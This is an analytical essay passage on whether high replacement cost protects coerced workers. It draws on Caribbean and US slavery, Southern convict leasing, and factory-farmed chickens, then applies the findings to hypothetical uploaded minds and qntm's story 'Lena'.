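The Caribbean sugar colonies are the standard example of cheap replacement. While ships kept bringing captives from Africa, a planter who wore out a slave could buy another. Spartacus Educational's *John Newton* quotes a pamphlet by Newton, a slave-ship captain who later campaigned against the trade. A planter on Antigua had told him that people there had calculated that it was much cheaper to strain slaves to the utmost and buy new ones than to give them moderate work and plenty of food so that they lived to old age. The planter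 could name several estates where slaves seldom lived more than nine years. Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* also states that wearing slaves out was generally cheaper before the 1760s, and reports that one in three newly imported slaves died within three years.

Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, and replacing a slave suddenly became expensive. If a high price protects slaves, they should have lived longer after the ban. At first sight they didn't. *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (Higman, 1986) gives a slave population of 775,000 in 1807 and 665,000 in 1834, a fall of 14%. The slave population fell in most of the big sugar colonies, with Barbados the important exception.

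The totals are misleading, however, because they combine Africans with people born on the island. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, separated the two groups using the registers that Jamaican owners had to file every three years. Deaths exceeded births by a widening margin mainly because the last captives to arrive from Africa were ageing and no young adults were being brought in to replace them. Among the island-born, births had caught up with deaths by the late 1820s, and many more infants and young children survived. A small child would not do productive work for years, so Ward concludes that owners were trying to maintain their capital over the long term. This is good evidence for the slaveholders' argument, since young children benefited most, and owners had previously found it cheaper to import captives than to raise children.

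Even so, the owners did not move people out of the work that was killing them. The historian Kenneth Morgan blames poor food and the harsh routine of sugar work for the failure of Jamaica's slaves to reproduce. Yet by Higman's figures, sugar's share of slaves rose after the ban, from 57% in 1810 to 63% in 1830 across the British Caribbean, and from 55% to 71% in the newer sugar colonies. Owners also briefly traded slaves between islands, moving them from poorer places such as the Bahamas to the sugar frontier. Scarce labour goes where it earns most, which in the Caribbean was sugar.

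Joseph Foster Barham II, who owned the Mesopotamia estate in Jamaica, was so appalled by the slave trade that he stopped buying newly arrived Africans in 1792, before the ban, and later voted in Parliament for abolition. In *Surviving Slavery*, Forster and Smith (2011) traced 1,111 people on the estate over seven decades. They found that women who first appeared in the records under Foster Barham were more likely to die than those who first appeared under the previous owner, but found no such difference for men. Brasenose College's *Research Sketch* of the study reports that women's risk of death rose by about 55% to 75%. Without new men to buy, the estate sent more women into the cane fields, and continuous field work cut survival times by roughly 30%.

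Scarcity probably raised both sides of the inequality at Mesopotamia. A dead worker became harder to replace, which raised $R$, but the cane still needed cutting, so an extra day's labour from anyone who could hold a tool was also worth more, which raised $g$. This is only one estate, and the change of owner brought other changes, but the case is a reason not to assume that making workers harder to replace will make their lives easier. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model gives a similar reason for caution about scarce workers and coercion.

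### The American South

The United States banned slave imports in 1808. The census counted about 1.2 million slaves in 1810 and 3.95 million in 1860. That is growth of 2.4% a year, very little of it from smuggling. A population's birth rate is hardly ever much above 5% a year, so the death rate can't have been much above 3%. By 1860 a young man fit for field work sold for well over $1,000.

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* attributes this partly to the import ban, which gave owners a strong motive to preserve their workforce, and partly to low interest rates and a long peace, which made it worthwhile to raise a child who would not repay the cost for many years. The ban can't be the main cause, because births had exceeded deaths among mainland slaves for decades before 1808. Growing cotton and tobacco was also less deadly than growing sugar. But the rising price must have helped, and owners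 clearly saw births as income. A slaveholder wrote to Olmsted that planters ordered girls and women, married or not, to have children, and that he had known many girls "to be sold off, because they did not have children". A woman who bore children sold for between a sixth and a quarter more than one who didn't.

That letter describes how the high price that protected a slave could also threaten her. Her owner would lose that price if she died, but could collect it by selling her. Between 1790 and 1860, owners and traders moved about a million people from the older slave states to the cotton states, breaking up a great many families. The more a son was worth in New Orleans, the more tempting it was to sell him away from his mother in Virginia. The well-developed credit markets that Hansen cites against Hanson made this worse, because lenders could seize mortgaged slaves and sell them separately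 when an owner failed to pay.

Hansen also disputes Hanson's claim that the story of sexual abuse is overrated because white men fathered only 1% to 2% of slave babies. Hansen answers that nobody knows the figure. Some estimates are that low, but as many as 10% of former slaves who spoke to Black interviewers said that their father was white. Even a small percentage is compatible with a common practice, because most slaves lived on plantations with at least fifteen people. If fifty children were born on a plantation during one man's ownership, 2% of them is one child, so a large share of owners could have fathered a slave. The owner's financial interest did not protect the mother, because rape did not usually lower her price and her child was born a slave, which added to his property.

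Hansen's remaining correction concerns indentured servants, who agreed to work for a master for a fixed number of years. Hanson had described them as people who sold themselves into slavery for a limited time, but Hansen knows of no historian who considers the two equivalent. The difference matters for the argument about price because a master could lose only the years left on a servant's contract. Richard Ligon, an Englishman who lived in Barbados in the late 1640s, thought that servants there had worse lives than slaves because planters took more care of people who were theirs forever than of those who were theirs for five years.

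### Convicts at $25 a year

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery except as a punishment for crime. After the Civil War the Southern states had little money to build prisons, so they leased their prisoners, most of them Black, to railroads, mines and plantations. The lessee fed, housed and worked them. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *The New South and the New Slavery* reports that Georgia's first lease, in 1868, cost $2,500 for 100 prisoners for a year, or $25 each. According to a first-hand account in Digital History's *New Slavery in the South*, a later lessee paid about $200 a year per man, which included guards, doctors and inquests supplied by the state.

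The best-known history of convict leasing is Mancini (1996), *One Dies, Get Another*. Its title comes from a Southern delegate to an 1883 conference on charities, who said that owners used to take care of a good slave, but nobody owned the convicts. In a review of the book, Brinkley (1999) makes the same point in economic terms: when an asset costs nothing to replace, every dollar spent maintaining it lowers profit.

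Leased convicts died at high rates. The novelist George W. Cable took most of the death rates in *The Convict Lease System in the Southern States* (1885) from the prisons' own reports. Johnson's *Convict-Lease System in the Southern States* (1903) looks back on the Mississippi system after its abolition, and the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System* covers the coal mines around Birmingham.

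| Prisoners | Deaths per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, inside the prison, 1880–81 | 1.5% | Cable |
| Virginia, leased to a railroad, 1880–81 | 8.5%, or 11% with accidents | Cable |
| North Carolina, railroad gangs, 1879–80 | 11.5% | Cable |
| Texas, railroads and plantations, 1879–80 | just under 5% | Cable |
| Texas, wood-cutting camps, 1879–80 | over 25% | Cable |
| Louisiana, all state convicts, 1881 | 14% | Cable |
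| Mississippi, under the lease | usually about 10%, 17% in the worst year | Johnson |
| Alabama, Black leased convicts, 1873 | 25% | Brinkley |
| Alabama, Coalburg mine, report of 1895 | 9% | Encyclopedia of Alabama |

Some of these death figures are probably too low, because lessees got rid of dying prisoners. Coal companies in Alabama often sent them home. The Equal Justice Initiative (2020) reports that lessees in Mississippi took 204 prisoners in January 1887, and that by June twenty were dead and another twenty-three were back in the state penitentiary.

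Virginia offers the fairest comparison, since both groups were prisoners of the same state in the same year. Leased convicts on the railroad died at five to seven times the rate of those kept in prison. Their work was more dangerous, but lessees generally took the strongest prisoners, so on health alone the leased men should have had a lower death rate.

Convicts stayed cheap to replace because the courts kept supplying more. In 1876 Mississippi made it grand larceny to steal a farm animal or anything worth $10, punishable by up to five years in prison. According to *Parchman Farm and Ordeal of Jim Crow* (2013), a review of David Oshinsky's history of the Mississippi system, the convict population quadrupled. Cable found a man in Georgia serving twenty years for stealing a hog.

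A committee of the Mississippi legislature inspected the camps in 1888 and called leasing worse than slavery, because it was "without any of the safeguards resulting from the ownership of the slave". Ruffin's opinion had pointed towards the same conclusion. The committee thought subleasing was doubly bad. Most of the convicts then worked for people who had rented them from a leaseholder, not directly from the state, and their guards, whom Johnson blames for much of the cruelty, had no money invested in the convicts.

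Slave owners had often been nearly as far away. Higman notes that most rural slaves in the British Caribbean belonged to absentees. A large sum at stake protects a worker only if the person giving the orders stands to lose it, and Hanson suggests that distant ownership encouraged working slaves to death because local managers were rewarded for short-term output.

### Rent, fines and inspectors

The price of leasing a convict rose over time. In 1888 the Tennessee Coal, Iron, and Railroad Company agreed to pay Alabama between $9 and $18.50 a month for each prisoner, depending on ability. The higher rent did not protect convicts as a high purchase price might have. An owner who has paid $1,000 for a worker loses that money when the worker dies, but a lessee who pays $18.50 a month just stops paying. While the convict is alive, a higher rent gives the lessee a reason to get more coal out of him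 each day. Rising rents did help to end the system. Mancini argues that moral opposition mattered little compared with rising lease prices and years of economic decline. Brinkley adds that leasing in Georgia ended when convicts cost as much as free workers, which is roughly what Domar's condition would predict.

Cheap convict labor also lowered free workers' pay. Brinkley reports that free miners' pay in Tennessee fell from $1.25 a ton to 50 cents wherever companies brought in convicts. The same could happen to free uploads competing with coerced ones.

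Fines reduced whatever they penalized. South Carolina was one of the few states that charged lessees for each escape, and by 1881 they owed it about $25,000. That year 36 of its 632 convicts escaped, or about 6%. North Carolina's railroad gangs lost 123 of roughly 776 convicts to escapes in 1880, or about 16%. Cable cites the fine as one reason for South Carolina's lower rate. But he also notes that the state would have had to report 40 escapes if four of the fugitives had not been "found drowned" within two or three days. Because lessees paid for escapes but not for deaths, the fine gave them a reason to recapture fugitives but not to bring them back alive.

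Inspection seems to have protected convicts more than price did. State prisoners in Alabama's coal mines had a board of inspectors who, under their capable chief, Reginald Dawson, reduced workloads and punishments and made sure that men left when their sentences ended. County prisoners, mostly convicted of lesser offences, had much less protection. In 1896 the mines held 1,710 state prisoners and 745 county prisoners. Over the previous two years, 233 state prisoners and 181 county prisoners had died, or roughly 7% and 12% a year. The two groups were not identical and worked in different mines, but coal companies could replace either kind of prisoner just as easily, so the gap is hard to explain by price.

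Mississippi offers similar evidence. In 1895 the state took its convicts back and put them to work on its own cotton farms. They still cost nothing to replace, and they earned the state at least $50,000 a year, yet Johnson says deaths fell to a third of the average under the lease. He was urging Georgia to follow Mississippi's example and may have made the farms sound better than they were. One of them became Parchman, where a federal judge found conditions unconstitutional in 1972 after prisoners described murders, rapes and beatings. Even so, a fall that large suggests that who ran the camps affected how many convicts died, independently of what a convict was worth.

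### What a price covers

The evidence supports a narrow version of the slaveholders' claim. Owners who could not cheaply replace their workers tended to keep them alive and fit to work, and took more trouble to raise enslaved children. Lessees of convicts, who had almost nothing invested in them, let men die at rates that no slave population could have survived for long. But a high price gave an owner no reason to avoid inflicting pain that left the worker's value intact. Buyers took scars as a sign of a troublesome slave, so an owner had a reason to avoid leaving them, but he could still whip carefully enough not to scar. A high price also did not protect people from being sold away from their families.

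Even the narrow version is less certain than the death rates suggest, because these regimes differed in much besides replacement cost. Sugar was harder on the body than cotton. Caribbean slaves ate worse, and many had just survived an ocean crossing. Convicts worked in tunnels, mines and swamps, and some arrived sick from filthy county jails. Their sentences would end and their children did not belong to the lessee, so he had less to gain from keeping convicts healthy, even if he had paid a high price for them. Voters also tolerated convict deaths for decades, though the same deaths among white men would have alarmed them. The comparison between slaves and convicts can't separate these causes. Ward's evidence on Jamaican children is better, because the price changed while the crop and the island stayed the same.

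### An upload with a backup

Whether an upload's controller is more like a slave owner or a lessee depends mostly on the backup. Suppose restoring a saved copy costs $c$, a day of the upload's work sells for $v$, and the last save was $s$ days ago. If the upload breaks down, the controller loses the cost of restoring it and, at worst, all the work since the save:

$$R = c + vs$$

Restoring Gerda costs $50 and a day of her work sells for about $67, so a host that backs her up every night can lose at most $117, compared with $300,000 without a backup. Converting these sums into working time makes them comparable with the historical ones.

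| Who is in control | What they lose if the worker dies or breaks down |
|---|---|
| Owner of a slave in the 1850s | The price, equal to about seven to ten years' hire |
| Lessee of a convict | Fees already paid, for a month or at most a year |
| Gerda's host, with no backup | $300,000, or twelve and a half years of sales |
| Gerda's host, with last night's backup | $117, or less than two days of sales |

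A host, then, has about as much to lose as a slave owner had if it keeps no backup, but less than the lessee of a convict if it keeps one. Never letting Gerda rest brings in an extra $10 a day. With a nightly backup, this is profitable as long as she lasts twelve days before breaking down. Without a backup, she would have to last 30,000 days, or 82 years.

A backup would also remove a limit that restrained even very harsh owners. A planter who overworked his slaves at harvest had to rely on exhausted people for the next planting, but the owner of an uploaded mind could restore it from a copy saved before the work began.

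The damage would not be visible afterwards either. The investigations in Mississippi began in 1884 because a group of convicts came back from a delta plantation to the main prison at Jackson in such a deplorable state that the legislature had to ask what had happened. A restored Gerda would be in perfect condition and remember nothing of the last twelve days, so if her brother asked how she was, she would truthfully say that she was fine.

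### When an upload would stay expensive

Some uploads would be hard to replace even with backups, because the latest save is not always worth restoring. Suppose Gerda spends six months learning a difficult client's files while overwork slowly wears her down. Last night's save contains both the knowledge and the exhaustion. The last healthy save is six months old and lacks that knowledge. If the knowledge is worth $6,000, going back costs the host $6,050, and six months of overwork earned it only $1,800, so the host would do better to let her rest. This protection should be strongest for uploads whose value lies in long, continuous experience, and weakest for those who do the same task every day. It disappears if the host learns to remove the exhaustion and keep the knowledge, or trains a second copy without tiring it.

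A contract could also keep an upload expensive. For example, a firm might inherit the scan of an engineer with a rare skill and license only five copies at a time. Each copy costs $400,000 for ten years, paid in advance, and runs on sealed hardware so that the customer can't copy her or back her up. A customer who drove her to collapse in the first year would lose most of that money, so it has the slave owner's reason to keep her well enough to work. But the firm could make another copy for $50, so the protection comes entirely from the terms of the licence, and small changes to them would undo it. If the firm charged by the month, the customer would be in the position of a convict lessee. If it replaced broken copies free of charge, $R$ would fall to the cost of the interruption.

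The high price would also make her more attractive to steal. It wouldn't make the thief any more careful with her, because he paid nothing for the licence and can make as many backups as he likes.

Her lawful customers might treat her decently and still be reluctant to let her go. Coal officials in Alabama often faked reports of bad conduct to lengthen the sentences of experienced miners.

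## Farmed animals: suffering as a by-product of output

Writers on digital minds use factory farming as their main precedent because it became enormous without anybody wanting the animals to suffer. Unlike an overseer who whipped a slave, a farmer whose chickens can barely walk does not mean to hurt them.

According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, people killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, most of them chickens. The human population roughly doubled in that time, so the number of animals killed per person rose from about three a year to about nine. DiGiovanni thinks factory farming plausibly accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Baumann expects that economic pressures like those behind factory farming could act on artificial minds. Animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that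 a company might train a digital mind faster with something like pain than without it.

Farmed animals have suffered even in societies that disapprove of hurting animals. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee's *Economics and Farm Animal Welfare* (2011) cites a survey in which 96% of 600 people agreed that we have a moral obligation to safeguard animals' welfare. The committee, which wrote the report to advise the British government, calls farm animals' suffering a largely unwanted by-product and compares it to industrial pollution. But pollution usually makes a product cheaper by harming people outside the factory, whereas farm animals are part of the production process, and a sick cow gives less milk. So it isn't obvious why farmers would let their animals suffer.

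### McInerney's curve

The agricultural economist John McInerney (2002) answered this with a curve, which he used again in a 2004 report to the British government. It plots how well off an animal seems to be against how much its owner gets from it. McInerney didn't measure the curve, and the figures below are invented to show its shape.

| How the cow lives | Milk, litres a year | Welfare, out of 10 | Cost per litre |
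|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | 500 | 5 | – |
| Fed, sheltered, treated when ill | 3,000 | 8 | 50 cents |
| Bred for yield, on pasture | 6,000 | 7 | 40 cents |
| Indoors all year on rich feed | 9,000 | 4 | 35 cents |
| Pushed to her limit | 10,000 | 1 | 34 cents |

A wild cow has to find her own food and watch for wolves. When a farmer feeds and protects her, she is better off and gives more milk, so at first his interest and hers coincide. At 3,000 litres she is as well off as farming can make her. The farmer can still get more milk by breeding for yield, keeping her indoors and changing her feed, but each increase now makes her life worse. He has no reason to push her beyond 10,000 litres, because the stress would then reduce her output too.

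Competition pushes farmers past the point that is best for the cow. Suppose they all keep their cows at 3,000 litres and sell the milk for 50 cents a litre. A farmer who switches to the high-yielding breed makes an extra 10 cents on every litre. Others copy him, the price falls towards 40 cents, and those who didn't switch now lose money. The same thing happens at the next step, and once the price reaches 34 cents, anyone who still keeps cows the old way loses 16 cents a litre, however much he cares about them. If the law forbids the last step, farmers settle just short of it.

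McInerney (2016), in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, calls farm animals' welfare a "free good" that farmers inevitably over-exploit. A farmer has to buy feed, but he can make a cow less comfortable without paying anyone.

The Farm Animal Welfare Committee points out that most farmers care about their animals, their way of life and what their neighbours think, as well as profit. But these concerns restrain small family farms with cattle and sheep more than the pig and poultry business, which large companies often run. Uploads would probably be more like poultry, since a host with ten thousand copies of Gerda would be unlikely to know any of them personally.

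The last steps along the curve reduce welfare the most for the least gain. In the table, going from 9,000 to 10,000 litres lowers the cow's welfare by three points and saves a cent a litre. McInerney argues that farmers could therefore undo the worst excesses of intensive farming at little cost. The effect on shoppers would be even smaller, because on average only about a quarter of what they pay for food goes to the farm, so a 10% rise in farm costs adds about 2.5% to the shop price. When Britain banned the narrow stalls that held pregnant sows, the cost of producing pigmeat rose by 5%, and by one estimate the shop price needed to rise by only 1%.

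But a farmer who takes that step back alone still loses a cent on every litre, unless his customers know about it and are willing to pay for it. Because no one can afford to go first, a reform can fail for decades even if it would cost each farmer almost nothing once all of them adopted it.

### Lame chickens

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, are a good test of McInerney's curve because researchers have measured both how fast they grow and how well they walk. In 2002 McInerney reported that a typical broiler reached two kilograms in 40 days, compared with 70 in the past.

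For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues sent trained vets to 176 flocks belonging to five companies that together raised more than half of Britain's broilers. About three days before slaughter, the vets scored at least 250 birds in each flock from 0 (walks normally) to 5 (cannot stand), for a total of about 51,000 birds, counting return visits to some flocks. Of the birds this sample represented, 27.6% scored 3 or worse and 3.3% could hardly walk. Birds that score 3 may well be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler*, a 2022 study, cites experiments in which lame chickens chose feed containing painkillers, and others in which painkillers improved their walking.

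The vets also recorded about 150 facts about how each farm kept its birds. Birds walked about 0.05 points worse for each extra day of age. They walked better if they had more hours of darkness, ate some whole wheat, or had dusty or broken feed pellets. Knowles and colleagues think all three helped by slowing growth, since chickens eat little in the dark, digest whole wheat slowly and eat less when the pellets are bad. A farmer who bought better feed would probably get heavier birds with worse legs. Because this was a survey rather than an experiment, other differences between farms might explain some of these effects. But the effects are consistent with each other, and Knowles and colleagues expected most remedies to reduce production.

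A lame bird grows less well than it might, which should worry the farmer. But what the farmer has to pay for is the shed. If $n$ birds each earn a margin of $m$ after the cost of chicks and feed, and the shed costs $F$, then the profit is

$$\text{profit} = n \times m - F$$

Another bird earns $m$, but crowding lowers the margin on each of the $n$ birds already there. If it lowers each one's margin by $d$, the extra bird raises total profit as long as $m > n \times d$. Suppose a shed holds 15,000 birds that earn 40 cents each, or $6,000. With 24,000 birds, each might earn only 32 cents, but together they would earn $7,680. The farmer makes more money even though every bird is doing worse by the farmer's own measure. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* confirms that returns from broilers rise with crowding, and the Farm Animal Welfare Committee uses the same reasoning to explain why farmers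 often don't give animals more room even when each animal would grow better.

*Chicken welfare is influenced more by housing conditions than by stocking density* (Dawkins, Donnelly and Jones, 2004) reports an experiment on crowding with 2.7 million birds. Ten companies let the researchers randomly assign sheds to one of five densities, from 30 to 46 kilograms of chicken per square metre, and otherwise raised the birds as usual. Between the lowest and highest densities, daily weight gain per bird fell from 50.3 to 47.7 grams, and the share of birds that walked perfectly fell from 80.8% to 61.1%.

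Over forty days, crowding makes each bird about 5% lighter but raises the shed's total output by about 50%. In a 1,000-square-metre shed that met these targets, the number of birds would rise from about 14,900 to 24,100, and the number that walked imperfectly from about 2,900 to 9,400.

Even so, Dawkins and colleagues found that crowding mattered less than which company ran the shed. Crowding had no detectable effect on how many birds died or how many the farmers killed as unfit. Those numbers varied widely between companies, partly because some kept the air and litter drier than others. Deaths ranged from 1.4% in the best shed to 14.7% in the worst. The researchers scored the walk of only ten birds per shed, so they might have missed small effects of crowding on legs. But Knowles and colleagues, who scored far more birds, also found a modest effect. In their model, raising the density from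 30 to 46 kilograms per square metre worsens the average score by 0.2 points, about as much as four extra days of growth.

Companies differed in the later study too. In one of them, 8.5% of the birds scored 3 or worse on the first visit, while in the other four it was between 23% and 30%. All five sold chicken in the same market, so competition evidently didn't force them all to the same level of lameness. Some companies may have accepted slower growth, and others may have been bad at keeping chickens. A badly run shed lies below McInerney's curve, so its owner could make more money and have healthier birds at the same time. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee gives other examples, such as soft bedding that makes cows produce more milk. An incompetent host might likewise make uploads miserable without gaining anything from it. Competition would tend to remove that kind of misery, but it would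 also tend to add misery that increases profit.

### What has changed since

Conventional broilers now grow even faster. The chickens that Dawkins and colleagues studied gained an average of 49 grams a day, while *In pursuit of a better broiler* reports more than 60 grams a day for conventional breeds, which reach about 2.5 kilograms in 40 days.

Some farmers raise slower-growing breeds instead. In *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics*, another study from 2022, these birds walked better than fast-growing ones but didn't consistently have fewer leg disorders. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study, found leg disorders in more than 10% of the birds that died or were put down, with no significant difference between types of production. Slower growth therefore seems to help birds walk, but it doesn't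 reliably prevent leg disorders.

In 2007 the European Union agreed on rules, due to take effect in 2010, that limit crowding on farms where too many birds have died in recent flocks. Knowles and colleagues worried that farmers would leave lame birds alive, because any they put down would count as deaths. South Carolina's fines for escaped convicts had a similar flaw.

Customers have also had some effect. Chicken raised to higher welfare standards went from 5% to 15% of British production in 2007, and to 20% in 2008, when celebrity chefs made television programmes about broilers. The share hardly changed in 2009.

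### Deciding that animals have less of a mind

People who benefit from a harm may also persuade themselves that it isn't one. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, asked 66 meat-eating students in Australia to rate the minds of a cow and a sheep on a scale from 1 to 7, for abilities such as feeling pain and making plans. They told the students that one animal would go on grazing with its herd and the other would go to the abattoir. The grazing animal scored 4.30 on average and the one bound for slaughter 4.08. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the study with 959 people and found a slightly smaller effect, 0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.40.

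In both experiments, everybody rated the grazing animal before the one bound for slaughter, so some of the drop might come from answering the same questions a second time. Other experiments don't depend on that order. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), people ate either dried beef or dried nuts and then judged a cow. Those who had eaten beef thought the cow deserved less moral concern, though eating it lowered their view of the cow's mind only indirectly. *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) describes a finding by Bastian and colleagues that people credited farm animals with less of a mind when they expected to eat beef than when they expected to eat an apple.

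Bastian and colleagues also had students rate 32 species, and the more edible they found an animal, the less of a mind they thought it had. Jacobs and colleagues found the same. Seeing an animal as food may lead people to think it has less of a mind, or people may prefer not to eat animals that seem clever.

The effect is probably real but small. A shift of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale is far from denying that cows have minds, and the participants only ate meat rather than earning a living from it. Ignorance may do more to keep factory farming going. In a 2007 European survey, 85% of people said they knew little about farming practice.

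Uploads would make this kind of self-deception easier. A shopper has to ignore most of what biologists believe to think that a cow feels nothing. Someone who makes money from uploads could agree with Caplan, whose argument is decent and already supports the conclusion they want. But an upload would remember being human and could argue back.

### How far an upload resembles a chicken

The comparison is weakest on effort. A broiler only has to eat to gain weight, and breeders have given it a huge appetite, so a lame bird can still be profitable. Gerda has to read a claim and notice that the dates don't match. If Fenoaltea was right that fear spoils careful work, much of her misery would lead to mistakes. The point on McInerney's curve where she is happiest might then be close to the point where she produces most, in which case competition would do her little harm. For dull work that needs little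 care, the two points could be as far apart as they are for chickens.

The reasoning about the shed applies even to careful work, with the computer in place of the shed. Suppose Gerda assesses five claims an hour if she works eight hours a day, but only four an hour if she works sixteen. The longer day makes her slower, but she completes 64 claims instead of 40. Her computer costs $500 a month either way, so the cost per claim falls from about 42 cents to 26. A host that let her stop after eight hours would have trouble matching that price.

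If restarting an upload cost pennies instead of Gerda's $50, the host would profit more by using Hanson's eight-hour copies, and none of the uploads would be exhausted. A chicken with bad legs, by contrast, has them until slaughter. The copies' lives might still be bad, since they would consist of nothing but work, but not in the way life in a crowded shed is bad.

An upload can also complain and refuse. Knowles and colleagues needed vets to watch 51,000 birds walk to learn how they were faring, but Gerda could tell anyone her host let her speak to how she was. Unlike a hen, who can't withhold her eggs until she gets a perch, Gerda could stop assessing claims until she got her evenings back, and a host with a deadline might agree.

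But the host can practise the negotiation. It could make fifty copies of Gerda at the moment she refuses, offer each a different deal, and then offer the original the least generous deal that any of them accepted. Gerda would think she was bargaining for the first time, while the host already knew what she would accept. Her power to refuse would still get her something, because a host can't get claims out of a copy that won't work on any terms, but it would get her much less than it would get a human employee.

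Selection could help uploads more than bargaining. Breeders selected chickens for cheap meat, and the birds developed bad legs as a result. Caplan expects buyers of uploads to look for docility, but they could also choose people who like the work. Willingness alone is weak evidence of welfare, since broilers eat eagerly despite their bad legs. But finding somebody who enjoys assessing claims would be cheap at scale. If a host spent $1 million on interviews and ran 100,000 copies of the person it chose, the search would add a one-time cost of $10 per copy. A farmer who switches to a slower-growing chicken keeps paying more for every bird. Competition therefore need not drive out a host that selects for happiness, but it wouldn't force hosts to do so unless happy people were also the cheapest workers.

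Customers would be little help, because they couldn't see the difference. NZIER's *Turkey economics* (2009), a short paper from a New Zealand research institute, calls animal welfare a "credence good", which means that buyers can't judge it even after they have eaten the product. Free-range eggs are the main exception. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee credits their success to three things: cages and free range are easy to tell apart, the law requires labels with agreed definitions, and people buy about as many eggs whatever the price. A letter deciding an insurance claim reads the same whether Gerda wrote it in her eighth hour of work or her sixteenth.

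Gerda's longer day saves 16 cents a claim. Most customers would happily pay that much to let her rest if they could be sure she was resting. Checking would mean inspecting the host's computers, which is harder than inspecting a poultry shed. An inspector can walk through a shed and count the birds, but a host could show the inspector one contented copy of Gerda and run the other ten thousand on machines in another country.

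## A scan that others control: the story "Lena" and the HeLa cells

Gerda's host sells her work, so it has a reason to keep her file away from its rivals. If the file got out and the law let anyone run it, she would have thousands of controllers, and none of them would lose anything when another mistreated her. "Lena" (2021), a short story by the British writer qntm (Sam Hughes), describes in detail how a volunteer could lose control of his own scan in this way, though as fiction it isn't evidence of what people would do with uploads. The nearest real case is the HeLa cell line, which began with one woman's tumour.

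### The first scan that ran

qntm wrote "Lena" as an encyclopedia article from the future. In 2031 researchers at the University of New Mexico scan the living brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, and make the first upload that runs without crashing. Acevedo becomes famous and guards the file carefully. Over the next eighteen years other laboratories receive more than eighty copies, each with his permission or that of an organisation he founds to manage the rights.

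In 2049 it becomes known that people have been sharing the file without permission. Acevedo tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how anyone uses the scan. The rulings leave the file free to copy, according to a post in the LessWrong discussion *Lena (MMAcevedo)*. By the time of the article, copies have lived a combined total of more than 152 billion years, about 2.5 billion times Acevedo's own 62-year lifespan. Several million copies are running at any moment.

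While he had legal control, Acevedo could refuse a laboratory's request to use his scan, but he couldn't stop laboratories from using it without asking or take back a copy he had already allowed. A few countries ban the use of his scan, but the bans have no effect elsewhere. Near the end of his life, he calls the upload his greatest mistake and wants every copy deleted.

### Lies about the date

Each time an operator starts the file, the upload remembers the scan and nothing after it. Most uploads in the story wake up terrified, because the people they were copied from had heard what happens to uploads. Operators subdue them with procedures such as "red-washing", which the article never explains. Acevedo was scanned before anyone knew of the danger, so his upload wakes up cheerful and asks which experiment it is there for. Operators can skip these procedures with his upload, and on suitable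 jobs it spends 99.4% of its running time working.

They keep the upload cheerful by lying to it. Through years of trial and error, they have learned to say that it is the spring of 2033. If they say 2031 or 2032, the upload notices that its virtual surroundings are too good for the period, and if they say 2045, it wants to know what has happened in the world. When it asks to speak to the real Acevedo, they explain that he is overworked because the research is going so well. When a job requires the true date, they give it a short, largely invented history in which Acevedo is enjoying his retirement. Acevedo is in fact dead, but telling the upload this makes it withdraw and stop cooperating.

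On dull jobs such as driving or sorting images, the upload works less well after 200 to 300 subjective hours and rebels within another hundred. "Red motivation", apparently some kind of pain or threat, doesn't help much. But a fresh copy costs nothing, so the operator can delete the rebel and start again, and the next copy goes through the same two weeks.

In stickynotememo's *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a Hacker News discussion, a reader called TophWells finds it odd that operators subdue the other uploads at every start when they could do it once and save the result. The objection is fair, and Acevedo's cheerful temper would be worth less than it is in the story if owners copied minds they had already subdued.

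TophWells also thinks that such objections miss the point, and qntm would probably agree. In 2022 qntm published a commentary called "'Lena' isn't about uploading". Another reader in the same discussion quotes a passage about a business whose workers' humanity is "abstracted away behind an API", an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The customer sends in a task, gets back a result and never meets whoever did the work. qntm had present-day employers in mind. When people argued about the story's meaning, qntm replied that readers may have an opinion about what a thing is about, "but I do too", in a comment reposted in the MetaFilter thread *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022).

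### An outdated worker who costs nothing

The upload knows nothing about events after 2031. It is good at analysing companies and writing reports, but from the 2060s its reports get worse because technology, politics and society have changed, a problem qntm calls "context drift". An operator could teach it about the missing decades, but this would use up running time and reveal the lie about the date. The upload is therefore harder to deceive in jobs that depend more on knowing the present.

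In the story, the industry considers the file obsolete but still uses it, partly because it is free. Suppose, using invented figures, that any upload costs $400 a month to run. A recently scanned analyst does $700 worth of work, but her owner charges a licence fee of $250, which leaves the host $50. Acevedo's upload does only $500 worth of work but needs no licence, so the host keeps $100. Hosts would keep running him until his work was worth less than the electricity and hardware, even if better workers had been available for decades.

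### Why nobody can buy him out

Suppose 100,000 hosts each make that $100 a month. Together they make $10 million a month from the file, but nobody will pay for a copy because any host can give one away.

A rich admirer could look after one copy, as Gerda's brother does. To end the exploitation, though, the admirer would have to pay every host to delete the file. Even if 99,999 hosts deleted it, the last one could supply the others again, and any host might keep a hidden copy and ask for a second payment. Somebody who cared about the upload could therefore offer more than it was worth to all its users combined and still fail to end the exploitation.

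The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs are low enough, people will reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the legal right at the start. Bargaining over a file like this is easy only if Acevedo holds the right to forbid copying. A host that wants to use his scan then needs only his permission, which he can refuse. If the law lets everyone copy, he has to make a deal with all of them and trust them to keep it. So the outcome depends almost entirely on who holds the right at the start. A right to forbid copying wouldn't stop people with stolen copies and secret computers, but it would close the open market in which most of the story's millions of copies work.

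### The picture behind the title

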